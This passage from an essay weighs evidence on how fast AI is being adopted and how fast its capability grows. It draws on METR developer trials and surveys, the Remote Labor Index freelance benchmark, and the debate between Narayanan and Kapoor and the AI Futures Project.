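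Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers didn't want to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a lower hourly rate ($50 instead of $150) made recruitment harder. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran agents in the background while they worked on something else, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

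Such a trial will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because the trial loses the people and tasks that gain most from AI. The developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that they find it valuable, but it doesn't prove that they are faster with it, since the developers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it wasn't.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use it to make an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of days, though the project hardly needed one. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered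 the first trial.

### A test on paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index resembles real jobs more closely than most benchmarks do. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to Scale AI, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

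The best score rose from 2.5% at launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since.

These scores support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the gap between exams and useful work. Models that beat experts on PhD-level science questions still failed at more than four out of five freelance projects. The automation rate doesn't measure how much of the projects' total value the models could have earned. The projects were worth $144,000 in total and averaged $600, three times the median, so a few large ones account for much of the value.

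But the gap is closing fast. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% is a gain of 2.0 in log-odds over nine months, which is faster than on the MIT FutureTech tasks (about 0.4 a year) or METR's (about 1.8 a year). The starting figure is uncertain, because 2.5% is only six projects. If three more had passed at launch, the gain would have been 1.6, which is still fast.

A high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer's client has already worked out what to ask for, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

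### AI companies as their own first customers

The most direct reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The reply argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may reject a sepsis predictor, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. *AI as Normal Technology* counters with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys measured different things, so neither refutes the other.

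Adoption by the AI companies themselves matters more to whether an explosion happens than adoption elsewhere. These companies face little regulation, know how to use AI and can put a new model to work before anyone outside has seen it. The AI Futures Project therefore holds that worries about slow diffusion "lose most of their force" there. The loop in which AI improves AI runs inside a few companies and doesn't depend on whether accountants or hospitals have changed how they work.

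This seems right, and the evidence on research speed inside Anthropic fits it, though using AI heavily isn't the same as benefiting from it. METR (2026) calculated in July that an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic could mean either that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast and extra code was worth little, or that the speedup was much smaller and extra code was worth more.

Slow adoption could still hold back AI companies financially, because computing power is expensive and customers eventually have to pay for it. So far, investors have covered the shortfall. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, to $582 billion, according to Stanford HAI, before AI had any clear effect on national productivity.

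### Knowledge that comes only from use

Narayanan and Kapoor counter that capability itself can be slow to develop. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit (never written down), so a model can't learn it from text. Developers have to learn it through use, sector by sector and sometimes company by company, and privacy rules limit what they can share. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through a loop of practice and better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

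The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. On this view, self-driving cars have been slow because current AI needs so much data, which could improve. This is a good reply to the claim that there is a fixed speed limit, but it doesn't show how soon AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager. It also doesn't address delays that have causes outside the AI. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years can't finish sooner, even if the AI that designed it needs very little data.

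The counter-argument limits an explosion more in some fields than in others. AI research is closer to chess than to driving. The experiments run on computers, a failed one wastes computing time but endangers nobody, and the people with the tacit knowledge work at the companies that run them. Mathematics is closer still, since a computer can check a proof. A lack of real-world experience is a weak obstacle in those fields, but a much stronger one for a model that is supposed to run a hospital or set economic policy, where even a brilliant AI researcher would have a lot to learn on the job.

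### Slow effects and fast capability

The adoption evidence suggests that society has been slow to put AI to use. Most organisations had barely begun to use AI agents in 2025, the effect on national productivity has been small or uncertain, and the useful work AI does lags well behind its exam scores. Hospitals and courts will probably take years to make full use of existing models.

The evidence of slow adoption so far is much weaker support for the claim that the whole process will take decades. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the first four years of a ten-year delay could look just like the first four years of a forty-year one. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, similarly argues that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Some effects also need very few adopters. The AI Futures Project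 counts the military among the key users of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

Slow adoption can make later effects more abrupt. If models improve faster than organisations change, unused capability builds up, and a firm that reorganises in 2030 will gain several years of progress at once. Whether many firms would do so at the same time depends on what had been holding them back. Better AI could help with poor software or a lack of training, but legislators would still have to vote to change a licensing law.

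None of these figures is evidence about whether frontier models are improving faster, whether AI will automate AI research or whether a jump in ability is coming. An unreleased model has no customers, so US productivity would have grown by the same 2.1% whether the best unreleased model was slightly or vastly better than the public ones.
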